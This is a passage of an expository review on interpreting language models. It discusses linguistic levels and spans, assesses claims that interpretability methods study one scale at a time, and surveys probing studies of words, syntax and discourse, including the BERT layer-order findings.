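# Single-level and multi-scale methods for interpreting language models

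## Levels of language, spans of text and what a single-level study is

Interpretability researchers study what language models represent internally and how they compute their output. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. The largest have hundreds of billions of parameters, which are numbers learned in training rather than chosen by engineers. Researchers record the values a network computes as it processes a text, train small classifiers on those values, or alter the values to see how the output changes.

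Much of the work on interpreting language models takes its categories from linguistics. Linguists describe a text as a string of words, as sentences with grammatical structure, and as a discourse whose clauses and sentences relate to one another. Some critics object that interpretability methods study one of these levels at a time and so miss how the levels interact. "Level" and "scale" have at least five meanings in this literature, so judging the objection requires distinguishing these meanings.

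### How a transformer processes text

Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe step by step. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

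P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Inside the model each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. OPT-6.7b, a mid-sized model from Facebook, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. The vector that a model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer changes it by adding to it twice:

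state after attention = old state + output of the attention heads

new state = state after attention + output of the feedforward network

An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, the head compares that token's hidden state with itself and with the hidden states of all earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of those states. At "so" in "Bob is hungry, so", a head might put most of its weight on "hungry" and copy information about hunger to "so". The feedforward network processes each token separately, and its units are the model's neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

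Since every update is an addition, the final hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and feedforward networks. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed directly to a prediction. Linguistic levels are harder to separate, because a hidden state sits at one token but can carry information about everything before it. The state at "so" may encode which word it is, that it joins two clauses, and that a consequence follows. The architecture doesn't reserve a separate part of the vector for each of these.

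### Three levels in one pair of sentences

A convenient example comes from *Discursive Circuits* (2025), a paper on how language models handle relations between clauses:

- Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen.
- Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed.

The lexical level covers words and their meanings. "Hungry" means wanting food, a "canteen" is a place that serves it, and "closed" means that it is not serving now. The syntactic level covers sentence structure. The subject "canteen" is singular, so the verb has to be "is"; with "canteens" it would have to be "are". The discourse level covers relations between clauses and sentences, and the topic of a text. In the first sentence, "so" shows that going to the canteen follows from being hungry, a relation that *Discursive Circuits* labels Contingency. In the second, "but" shows that the canteen being closed is unexpected, a relation labeled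 Comparison.

The paper turns the pair into a test. It writes the original as (Arg₁, Arg₂, R, Conn), which stands for two clauses, the relation between them and the connective that signals it. The altered version, (Arg₁, Arg₂′, R′, Conn′), keeps the first clause and changes the other three. A model gets both possible endings, then "Bob is hungry" and "but", and should complete the text with "the canteen is closed". If "so" replaces "but", the right answer becomes "he goes to the canteen". Both endings are grammatical, so a model cannot choose between them by grammar alone. It might still choose correctly using a crude association between "but" and negative words like "closed", which is a first sign of how hard the levels are to separate.

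The word "but" belongs to all three levels because it has a meaning, acts grammatically as a conjunction, and marks a relation between two statements. A level is therefore a way of describing a text. Whether a model's internals divide the same way is an empirical question.

### Level and span

Span is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, over which a property holds or a dependency reaches. On average it roughly tracks level, with words short, sentences longer and discourse longest, but there are exceptions in both directions. Ferrando and colleagues ask in their primer why the verb in "A report about the Impressionists has" is "has" and not "have". The verb agrees with "report", four words back, despite the plural noun in between. In "the canteen is", the same rule at the same level links two neighbouring words.

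| Level | Short span | Long span |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Closed" means "not serving", because "the canteen is" comes just before it | "Canteen" means a dining hall and not a water flask, because the story opened in a factory |
| Syntactic | "Canteen" agrees with "is" | "Report" agrees with "has" across "about the Impressionists" |
| Discourse | "But" opposes two neighbouring clauses | The last paragraph of an essay answers a question from the first |

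If a method separates activations that change at every token from those that stay steady for a hundred tokens, it has sorted them by span, not by level of language. A researcher needs further evidence, such as text with labelled discourse relations, to show that the steady activations carry information about discourse, because they might equally well reflect the language the text is in or the fact that it is all inside quotation marks.

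### Three other meanings of scale

In much of the machine-learning literature, "scale" means a model's size, measured in parameters. A study that compares a small model with one ten times larger covers two scales in this sense, but it may still examine only verb agreement.

"Scale" can also mean the size of the component under study. A neuron is one number, an attention head is a block of matrices, and a layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons. Component size does not by definition correspond to linguistic level. A single neuron could respond to the topic of a document, and a whole layer could process mostly word-level information. The idea that early layers handle words and late layers handle discourse is a hypothesis about depth that needs to be tested in each model.

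The last meaning comes from neuroscience. David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing any system that processes information. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) urges interpretability researchers to adopt them, and illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal, add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum goes over nine. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out those steps.

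He and his colleagues apply the scheme to grammar. "This model can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational claim, "It finds the subject, works out the subject's number and matches the verb to it" is an algorithmic claim, and "These neurons encode the number of the subject" is a claim about implementation. They suggest that each study should state which of the three it addresses, since covering all of them at once may not be feasible, and they judge that past interpretability work has concentrated on implementation. All three claims in the example are about syntax, so a research programme could cover all of Marr's levels and still study only subject-verb agreement, even though the paper's title sounds like a remedy for single-level research.

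### The claim that methods study one scale at a time

The objection to single-level work comes from two companion preprints by Zhang and Dong, both from May 2025. *Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory*, which proposes its own framework, divides text generation into three scales: global context, intermediate structure and local word choices. It says existing methods "typically focus on only one of these scales in isolation". *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment* describes the same problem as a gap in research, saying that studies "often focus on a single semantic level" or merely compare layers.

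"Typically" and "often" make this a claim about frequency, so a few examples would neither refute nor establish it.

The three scales also differ from the three linguistic levels. In *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment*, the local scale covers word choice, phrase structure and fine-grained syntax, the intermediate scale covers relations between sentences and logical transitions, and the global scale covers topic, sentiment, style and discourse structure. The contrast in "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed" doesn't clearly belong to any one of these scales. It is intermediate as a logical transition and global as a piece of discourse structure, yet it fits inside one sentence of eight words. The placement of syntax also varies. In *Multi-Scale Probabilistic Generation Theory*, Zhang and Dong treat it as local when they define the scales and train their classifiers, but as intermediate when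 they label their corpus. Their "scale" combines linguistic level with span of text, so the same study of syntax could be classed as local or intermediate.

Zhang and Dong cite two works in support. The first, Belinkov and Glass's 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, sorts research on what neural networks learn about language by method, by linguistic phenomenon and by the part of the network studied. Belinkov and Glass do not say that methods stick to one scale, and their main example suggests otherwise. In that example, Shi and colleagues (2016) ran English-to-French and English-to-German translation models on an annotated corpus and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states to predict syntactic properties. They found syntactic information about both single words and whole sentences, with local features mostly in the lower layer and more global ones in the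 upper layer. The experiment therefore covers two scales, in Zhang and Dong's loose sense of the word.

One remark in the survey comes closer to the complaint. Belinkov and Glass find it "difficult to synthesize a holistic picture" from such a diverse body of work. This is a weaker point, about the difficulty of combining results across studies, and it would hold even if every study covered several levels. They stress other gaps. Classifiers show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. In one study of translation models, a classifier recovered tense from the hidden states about 90% of the time, while the translations had the right tense only 79% of the time. Evaluation was often only qualitative, and most test sets were in English. The survey is also too old to be evidence of what methods for large language models typically did in 2025. It appeared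 in December 2018 and deals largely with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token after another.

In the second work, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested whether a model's hidden states reveal if a statement is true. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, with pairs such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34. They trained a small network to predict truth from the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Using each model's best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing would give 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b itself whether the sentences were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing.

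Truth, however, is not a lexical, syntactic or discourse property. "The canteen is closed" has the same words, the same grammar and the same relation to Bob's hunger whether the canteen is open or shut. Azaria and Mitchell study a single property, so the citation fits in that limited sense, but it is close to irrelevant as evidence about linguistic levels.

Azaria and Mitchell's results show, though they had not set out to test this, what a study of one property can miss. Their paper lists the classifier's scores for a few extra sentences, where a score near 1 means "true". "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scores 0.99, but with the rare word "basketeer", which they gloss as a basketball player, the score falls to 0.05. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts a more systematic failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found later. The classifier was trained only on affirmative statements and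 does not generalize to negated ones. The score was meant to reflect a property of the whole statement, but it depended on one word in the first case and on the form of the sentence in the second.

So neither citation supports the claim as worded, though the claim may still be true. Settling it requires counting studies, with a rule for deciding which ones are single-level.

### Four kinds of analysis

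A single-level study measures properties of only one level of language. For the sentences about Bob, it might report that a classifier can tell singular from plural using the hidden state at "canteen". The study would still be single-level if it followed agreement across fifty words, through all of Marr's levels, or in ten models of different sizes, because it would measure only syntax.

A side-by-side analysis runs the same method separately at several levels and then compares the results. For example, it might show that a classifier can detect the grammatical number of "canteen" from an early layer, but the contrast signalled by "but" only from a much later one. The experiment by Shi and colleagues follows this design, but both sets of properties were syntactic, so strictly it compares spans within one level.

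A joint analysis produces a single decomposition of a model's activations and assigns its parts to different levels or spans. It might split the hidden state at "closed" into parts for the word's meaning, its grammatical tie to "the canteen is" and the contrast with Bob's hunger, then check how closely the parts add up to the original vector. This is stricter than a side-by-side analysis, where two classifiers may both score well by using the same numbers in the vector, and comparing their scores would not reveal the overlap.

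A cross-level analysis measures how a model's representations at one level affect its behavior at another. For example, to test how the discourse relation affects word choice, a researcher might change the model's internal representation of that relation from contrast to consequence, leave the text unchanged, and report how much this lowers the probability of "closed" after "the canteen is".

An analysis can be joint or cross-level without being both. A decomposition can reconstruct the hidden state almost perfectly without showing whether its discourse part affects word choice. An experiment can show that effect without identifying what else the hidden state contains. Zhang and Dong ask for an account of both the "organisation" of meaning across scales, which calls for a joint analysis, and its "transfer" between them, which calls for a cross-level one.

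## How often each level is studied

Two reviews come closest to testing Zhang and Dong's claim that methods typically focus on one scale. One is about research on syntax, and the other is about research using probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic label from a model's hidden states. Neither review sorts studies into single-level and multi-level, but both show how much a typical study covers.

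### How much one study covers

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed research on what transformers know about syntax. They searched Google Scholar by keyword and followed references and citations from six earlier reviews, which gave them 636 candidate articles. They dropped those that were about other architectures, did not test syntax or had no experiments, which left 337, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025. They coded each article on 32 variables, such as the models, languages and methods it used, and sorted the syntactic phenomena into 11 categories.

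Of the articles, 62% deal with a single category and 24% with two. Most research covers formal syntax, which includes sentence structure, agreement, word order and parts of speech. Far less covers phenomena where grammar and meaning interact, such as negation, ellipsis and binding (the rules for which noun a word like "himself" can refer to), though models often do worse on these. On *BLiMP*, a widely used set of English test sentences where guessing would give 50%, the median model scores above 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on binding and quantifiers.

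Graichen and colleagues sort studies by method, using a division from Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). Behavioural studies look only at a model's output, for example by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to "Many girls insulted themselves" than to "Many girls insulted herself". Probing studies train classifiers on hidden states. Mechanistic studies examine components such as layers and neurons, often with probes or behavioural tests as well. Of the 337 articles, 140 are mechanistic. The three approaches have stayed fairly balanced, although probing has declined recently. Only 19% of the studies intervene on a model rather than just observing it.

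The range of models and languages is even narrower. BERT, an early transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Most articles (59%) test only models that read in both directions, 28% test only models that read left to right, as most current large language models do, and 13% test both kinds. English is the only language in 69% of the articles and appears in 91%.

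The database records which syntactic phenomena an article covers and omits anything else it tests, so the 62% is not the share of single-level studies. An article on agreement and discourse relations would be recorded under one category, agreement, even though it spans two levels. Three categories would be recorded for an article on agreement, word order and ellipsis, which is still single-level. The database includes a paper that tests discourse alongside syntax, the Holmes benchmark.

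Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed probing studies in *Holmes*. They searched about 28,000 papers, mostly from the main conferences on language processing between 2015 and August 2023, for the words "probe" and "probing", and found 493 matches. After reading these, removing some and adding well-known studies that the search had missed, they had 274 papers. Just over half aimed to test particular linguistic phenomena. Another 36% used probes to study some other question, such as what further training does to a model, and the remaining 12.5% were about the probing method itself.

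Together the 274 studies cover 289 tasks and 161 models, but unevenly. Researchers had tried 72% of the tasks on BERT, yet only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks. Part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task, had been tried on only 23% of the models. Larger models such as Llama-2 were almost absent. Waldis and colleagues conclude that each study, even a fundamental one, considers only a fraction of the tasks and models. Serikov, Protasov and colleagues had made much the same complaint two years earlier in *Universal and Independent* (2022), writing that probing studies concern individual languages and individual linguistic structures.

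There is good evidence that studies cover a narrow range of tasks, models and languages, but Waldis and colleagues do not report how many of the 274 studies stay within one level.

### Which levels get the attention

Waldis and colleagues give counts by type of phenomenon only for the 208 datasets in their benchmark, which they sorted into five types.

| Type | Datasets | What a probe has to predict for the sentence |
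|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | That "was" is correct and "were" would be wrong |
| Syntax | 75 | That "cucumber" is a singular noun |
| Semantics | 67 | That a phrase in it expresses direction |
| Reasoning | 19 | That it contains no negation |
| Discourse | 28 | That it is a "satellite", a unit that supports a more central one |

Discourse makes up 13% of the datasets in the benchmark by Waldis and colleagues, and syntax makes up 36%. These figures reflect which datasets they could find and chose to include by 2024, so they are a poor guide to what researchers study. The number of studies that use a given dataset may range from none to fifty. The benchmark also deliberately includes phenomena that researchers had rarely probed, such as rhetorical structure, which belongs to discourse, so the 13% could easily overstate discourse's share of research.

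It could also understate it, because the totals depend on where one draws the boundaries between levels. Waldis and colleagues classify subject-verb agreement as morphology, while Graichen and colleagues treat it as syntax. Coreference, or which expressions refer to the same thing, is discourse for Waldis and colleagues, but Graichen and colleagues put it in a syntactic category with binding. One task in SentEval, an older set of ten probing tasks, tests whether a probe can detect that two coordinated clauses have been swapped, as in "The canteen is closed, but Bob is hungry". SentEval and Holmes both classify this task as semantics, although a relation between clauses belongs to discourse.

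Without a count, this section relies on the judgements of people who know the literature. Serikov and colleagues say that most language-based probing tasks draw on morphology or syntax, and they cite two papers from 2021 as examples of probing for discourse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey from July 2026 that has not yet been peer-reviewed, describes minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail) and other targeted tests of syntax as effective for local grammar, but says they often neglect discourse, pragmatics and higher-level reasoning. Its table of minimal-pair datasets has 16 entries, in languages from Irish to Urdu. The dataset with the most languages covers 101 but has only two types of test. Researchers have extended minimal pairs to new languages much more readily than to new levels.

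Both judgements point the same way, and I see no reason to doubt them, but neither comes with numbers.

The survey defines linguistic competence as morphosyntax and formal semantics, and covers discourse only where mechanistic evidence links it directly to linguistic representations. Its stated aim is to find out what mechanistic work reveals about structured knowledge of language. Discourse takes up little room in the survey largely because of that definition, so its small share is not independent evidence that few mechanistic studies of discourse exist.

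The review of syntax has the same limit, but more severely. Graichen and colleagues searched for articles on syntax and found 337, so their review excluded papers purely about discourse relations. Comparing the amount of research on syntax and discourse would require a search for discourse research under the same rules. Even a complete count would not explain the imbalance, since a shortage of discourse studies could reflect a lack of interest or a lack of labelled text.

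### Test suites that cover several levels

The best evidence against Zhang and Dong's claim is that suites covering several levels already exist, and some predate it. Holmes is the broadest of those discussed here. Waldis and colleagues tested 59 models on its datasets, training a separate linear probe for each dataset on the output of a model's last layer. They also released FlashHolmes, a reduced version that needs about 3% of the computation. The approach is still in use. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which relates language models to brain activity, uses FlashHolmes with all five types.

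Other suites test a model's output. *BLiMP* has 67 datasets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, covering morphology, syntax and semantics, and each pair isolates one phenomenon. The diagnostic set of GLUE, a general test of language understanding, is broader. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) describes it as covering word meaning, predicate-argument structure, logic and common sense. One item pairs "The cat sat on the mat" with "The cat did not sit on the mat".

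A larger suite does not necessarily cover more levels. Serikov and colleagues used existing grammatical annotations to build 1,927 probing tasks for 104 languages. That is nearly ten times as many tasks as Holmes has datasets, but all of the tasks concern morphosyntactic features such as number and tense.

| Suite | What it covers | What it examines | Kind of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentEval | Surface properties, syntax, semantics | Hidden states | Side-by-side |
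| GLUE diagnostic set | Word meaning, sentence structure, logic, common sense | Output | Side-by-side |
| *BLiMP* | Morphology, syntax, semantics | Output probabilities | Side-by-side |
| Serikov and colleagues | Morphosyntax | Hidden states | Single-level, if morphology counts as grammar |
| Holmes | Morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning, discourse | Hidden states | Side-by-side |

Comparing levels side by side can reveal effects that a study of one level would miss. Waldis and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, tuning raised the winning rate, which is how often a model beats the others, by 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax, but lowered it by 3% for semantics and 1% for discourse. Someone who tested only grammar would have concluded that tuning improves a model's grasp of language in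 general. The discourse results varied widely between models, though. One tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 lost 13%, while a tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter model gained 13%.

Waldis and colleagues come closest to connecting the levels by testing whether models that rank high on one type also rank high on another. They measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average between types is 0.55. Discourse has the lowest average of the five types, 0.44, so a model's rank on grammar is a rather weak guide to its rank on discourse. Noise in the discourse scores may have lowered that figure somewhat.

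The correlation compares models with one another, so it gives little information about the inside of any one model. Larger models might do better at both syntax and discourse even if separate parts of the network handled the two. Holmes is not a joint analysis, because its separate probes do not divide a hidden state among the levels, and it is not a cross-level analysis, because it does not alter the models. The other four suites are also neither joint nor cross-level.

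Cross-level work is probably also uncommon in the wider literature on syntax. It requires an intervention, and 81% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed were purely observational. The other 19% used interventions, but an intervention can involve only syntax, as when researchers alter a model's representation of grammatical number and then check the verb.

### How far the claim holds

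The claim is wrong as a description of what methods can do. Linear probing is the most common method in the studies that Waldis and colleagues reviewed, and Holmes applies it to everything from verb forms to rhetorical structure. When a probing study covers only one level, the reason is the researchers' choice of labels, not a limit of the method.

The claim that researchers usually study one level at a time is plausible but unproven. The typical study is narrow, and informed observers agree that grammar gets more attention than discourse. However, none of these reviews includes a count of single-level studies. The counts that exist cover papers only up to August 2023 and July 2025, and a large share of those papers are about BERT. Researchers could test the claim directly without much difficulty by drawing a random sample of interpretability papers, not selected for any one level, and recording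 every level that each paper measures.

Researchers have measured several levels in the same models many times, but none of the suites described here shows how those levels fit together inside a model or affect one another. This is the strongest form of Zhang and Dong's claim, though not quite the form they gave it.

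## Probing studies of words, syntax and discourse

The best-known claim about how levels fit together inside a model comes from probing studies, which suggested that early layers handle grammar and later layers handle meaning and discourse. The claim was first made about BERT in 2019, and researchers have since looked for the same order in newer models. The strength of the evidence depends on what a probe measures, and a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the level it is meant to test.

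### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states carry the grammatical number of nouns. The procedure, which Waldis and colleagues also follow in Holmes, has four steps:

1. Freeze the model. Its parameters stay fixed, so the probe cannot improve its score by changing the model.
2. Collect hidden states. The researcher runs sentences through the model and saves the vector at each noun after a chosen layer, along with a label: "canteen" is singular, "offices" is plural.
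3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "plural" if the total is above some threshold.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that it did not see in training.

The score needs a baseline. If 70% of the nouns are singular, a classifier that always predicts "singular" is right 70% of the time. A score well above that means grammatical number is decodable at that layer. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer.

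Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for "well above". Serikov and colleagues illustrate this with probes for sentence length. Jawahar and colleagues (2019) reported accuracies of 69.5% to 96.2% for BERT and said only that the lower layers somehow represent length. Ravishankar and colleagues, who tested recurrent networks the same year, reported 38% to 51% and called this solid performance.

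The label also fixes the unit that the probe examines. In a common format, edge probing, the classifier receives the vectors for one stretch of text or for two, and nothing else from the sentence. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025), a paper on which kind of classifier suits such tasks, lists the standard datasets:

| Task | What a label describes | Possible labels | Training examples |
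|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | One word | 48 | 1,124,410 |
| Constituents | One phrase | 78 | 2,144,920 |
| Named entities | One name | 18 | 70,495 |
| Dependencies | Two words | 49 | 200,468 |
| Semantic roles | A verb and a phrase | 138 | 382,212 |
| Semantic proto-roles | A verb and a phrase | 20 | 4,879 |
| Coreference | Two expressions | 2 | 180,817 |

In "Mary pushed John", the semantic role label identifies Mary as the one who pushes, and a proto-role label records whether she is aware of doing it. A coreference label records whether "the interview" and a later "it" refer to the same thing.

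A probe trained on dependencies can therefore identify only grammatical links between two words. The same two vectors might also encode the topic of the document, but the probe would miss it because none of the 49 labels stands for a topic. Studying a second level requires a second set of labels and a second probe.

### Words: identity and inflection

At the word level, a probe can be trained to predict the word itself. Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained two kinds of probe on hidden states from 25 models, ranging from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. One kind predicts a word's lemma, or dictionary form, so "goes" and "went" both have the label "go". The other predicts inflection, such as past tense or plural.

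A word's lemma is easy to decode in early layers and gets harder with depth, but a linear probe can decode its inflection at every layer. Li and Subramani suggest that models discard the identity of the current word to form compact representations that help predict the next one. The pattern held across model families and sizes. Scores were lowest for Turkish, which builds long words out of many suffixes, and highest for Russian.

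The body of the paper goes further, saying that lexical information becomes non-linear with depth, meaning that it is still present but a weighted sum can no longer extract it. The paper's own comparison gives little support for this. A small neural network, which can detect non-linear patterns, did worse on lemmas than the linear classifier in all model families and languages, though the gap narrowed in later layers. The abstract's more limited claim that lexical identity weakens is safer.

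### Syntax: the structural probe

Grammatical number is a property of one word, whereas sentence structure is a tree in which every word except the root depends on another. Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether hidden states reproduce the distances between words in that tree. The systematic review *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) counts their paper among those that started this line of research.

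Take the sentence "The canteen near the offices closes". The root is "closes". "Canteen" hangs from "closes", and "offices" hangs from "canteen". The tree distance between two words is the number of steps from one to the other along the branches:

- "Canteen" and "closes" are four words apart in the text but one step apart in the tree.
- "Offices" and "closes" are neighbours in the text but two steps apart in the tree, because the path runs through "canteen".

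The probe computes a squared distance between the hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ of two words:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

B is a matrix that maps each hidden state to a shorter vector. Training adjusts B until the squared distances between these vectors come as close as possible to the tree distances in a large set of parsed sentences.

For a small worked case, suppose B turns each hidden state into just two numbers, and that "closes" becomes (0, 0), "canteen" becomes (1, 0) and "offices" becomes (1, 1). The squared distances are then:

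- "canteen" to "closes": 1² + 0² = 1
- "offices" to "canteen": 0² + 1² = 1
- "offices" to "closes": 1² + 1² = 2

All three equal the tree distances. The distances are squared because the two steps are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squares add up. The unsquared distance from "offices" to "closes" would be about 1.41, but the two words are 2 steps apart in the tree. A companion probe estimates how far a word is from the root by the squared length of the word's transformed vector, which here gives 0, 1 and 2.

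On real sentences, the match is only partial. Hewitt and Manning could recover much of the tree from BERT, but *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that structural probes tend to wrongly link words that are close together. In the example, this bias would make a probe more likely to link "offices" to "closes", the same mistake a model must avoid to get agreement right.

The structural probe covers far more of syntax than a probe for grammatical number does. It is still a single-level method, because all its training distances come from syntax trees of single sentences.

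### Discourse: clauses, sentences and documents

In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) put together seven probing tasks for discourse, meaning text longer than a sentence. One task is to choose which of several candidate sentences comes next, and another is to put shuffled sentences back in order. Others are to identify the connective that joins two pieces of text, such as "but" or "so", or to identify the more central of two units.

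They ran these tasks on seven models in four languages. BART, which has one stack of layers that reads text and another that writes it, did best overall, but only in the stack that reads. BERT did surprisingly well for an older model. The layers that best captured discourse differed substantially from model to model, which weakens any claim that discourse has a fixed place in the network.

All seven models date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design remains more relevant because it shows that a probe can take a pair of sentences or a whole passage as its unit, given enough labelled examples.

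### The order of levels in BERT, 2019 to 2022

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) uses edge probes in a side-by-side analysis to test whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence as the classical pipeline, a series of separate programs that engineers chained together before neural networks became standard. The first program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, semantic roles and coreference.

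They summarised each task's position in two ways. In the first, the probe reads a weighted mixture of all the layers, with weights sℓ that are learned along with the classifier and sum to one. The average layer under those weights is the task's centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × sℓ

The second measure, the expected layer, uses a series of probes. Probe 0 reads only the starting vectors, probe 1 may also use layer 1, probe 2 may use layers 1 and 2, and so on. The gain Δℓ is how much the score rises when layer ℓ becomes available:

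expected layer = Σ (ℓ × Δℓ) / Σ Δℓ, summed from layer 1 upwards

Here is an invented example with a three-layer model:

| Task | Layer 0 | Up to layer 1 | Up to layer 2 | Up to layer 3 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 70 | 85 | 90 | 91 | (1×15 + 2×5 + 3×1) / 21 = 1.3 |
| Coreference | 60 | 62 | 70 | 80 | (1×2 + 2×8 + 3×10) / 20 = 2.4 |

Part of speech comes earlier because most of its improvement occurs at layer 1. The comparison doesn't directly use the tasks' final scores of 91 and 80, which is sensible because scores on different tasks have different ceilings.

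Probes of BERT found that it resolves the tasks in the traditional order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles, coreference. Tenney and colleagues also noticed that individual sentences often depart from this order, though averaging over thousands of sentences hides this. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, the probes first label Toronto as a place. They switch to "organisation", meaning the team, only after later layers reveal that Toronto is the object of "smoked", so a decision from early in the pipeline changes because of one that should come later.

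The order quickly became a general description of BERT, helped by Jawahar and colleagues' similar finding that the lower layers encode surface features, the middle layers syntax and the upper layers semantics. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) tested the order with four tasks on a Dutch BERT and on multilingual BERT, and found roughly the same sequence in both. However, the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, and part-of-speech tagging fit the order less neatly when examined more closely. Serikov and colleagues' results also vary within a single level. In multilingual BERT, which has 12 layers, grammatical number was easiest to decode at layer 3 and pronoun type at layer 6.

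Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both of the 2019 studies and found the evidence for separate layers inconclusive. Their probe, GridLoc, takes account of a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed as well as the layer. They used it to find regularities stronger than the one by depth. They argue that layer depth may be the wrong way to explain BERT's linguistic organisation, but they don't claim that BERT lacks such organisation. Their conclusion fits the Toronto example better than a fixed sequence does.

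The tasks that come late also tend to involve longer spans, and ordering tasks by layer cannot separate the two effects. Jawahar and colleagues found that BERT needs deeper layers to track agreement when subject and verb are far apart, although agreement is syntax at any distance. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which criticises Tenney and colleagues for relying mainly on coarse accuracy scores, traced how individual syntax trees are built across BERT's layers. Small phrases such as a subject noun phrase appeared in lower layers, and the structure around the main verb appeared higher up. Both results concern syntax alone, and in both the depth rises with the size of the structure. Span length might therefore partly explain why discourse appears to come after syntax. A fair test would match the spans, for example by comparing agreement across twenty words with a contrast relation between two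 short neighbouring clauses. Another approach is to filter activations by how fast they change along the text and then probe what is left.

### The order in newer models

BERT processes text in both directions and is tiny by current standards, so the order might not carry over to today's models. Li and Subramani addressed this in a paper whose title and scope changed more than once. The early versions, posted between June and August 2025, were titled *Model Internal Sleuthing* and dealt with lemmas and inflection. *Echoes of BERT*, a later revision, added a comparison of eight tasks across the 25 models and made the pipeline its main subject.

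Li and Subramani reported that modern models repeat the order. In BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, early layers capture parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers capture named entities and semantic roles, and later layers capture coreference and relations. The three models differ in size and training data, and BERT also differs from the other two in reading direction. If the result holds, the order is not specific to BERT, which dates from 2018.

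Several things weaken it as evidence about the three levels. The version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 went back to the old title, and its abstract mentions only lexical identity and inflection. Abstracts are short, so the omission doesn't amount to a retraction, but the pipeline is no longer the paper's main claim. The inflection result also fits the pipeline's order poorly. The pipeline assigns grammar, which includes inflection, to early layers, but linear probes decode inflection from the first layer to the last.

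The "discourse" found in the later layers is also rather narrow. In edge probing, coreference concerns pairs of expressions, such as "the interview" and "it", and the usual relation task is to identify how two noun phrases in one sentence are connected, for example as cause and effect. Neither task covers relations between clauses, such as the contrast in "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed". Koto and colleagues' tasks do cover such relations, and the best layers for those tasks varied between models.

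Fine orderings can also depend on non-linguistic choices such as preprocessing. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* used 215 prompts in 16 categories, from spatial navigation to logical reasoning, and trained 128 probes on different layers. Some categories were decodable in earlier layers than others, and the pattern was broadly similar across architectures. But the ranking of categories from raw activations had a correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from rescaled activations. The study was also too small to detect agreement between models reliably unless the correlation was around 0.65 or higher, so it reports only early, middle and late phases. Its categories are types of task rather than levels of language, so the 0.287 figure doesn't transfer directly to Tenney's order, but any study that ranks layers should repeat the ranking with different preprocessing.

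### Three objections to probing and the replies

One long-standing worry is that a probe may learn the task itself. A large classifier with plenty of labelled data might memorise that "canteen" is a noun, and the model's hidden state would then contribute only a way of recognising the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check, the control task. They gave every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs: "canteen" might always be 12 and "hungry" always 31. Since these labels mean nothing, a probe can only memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

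selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

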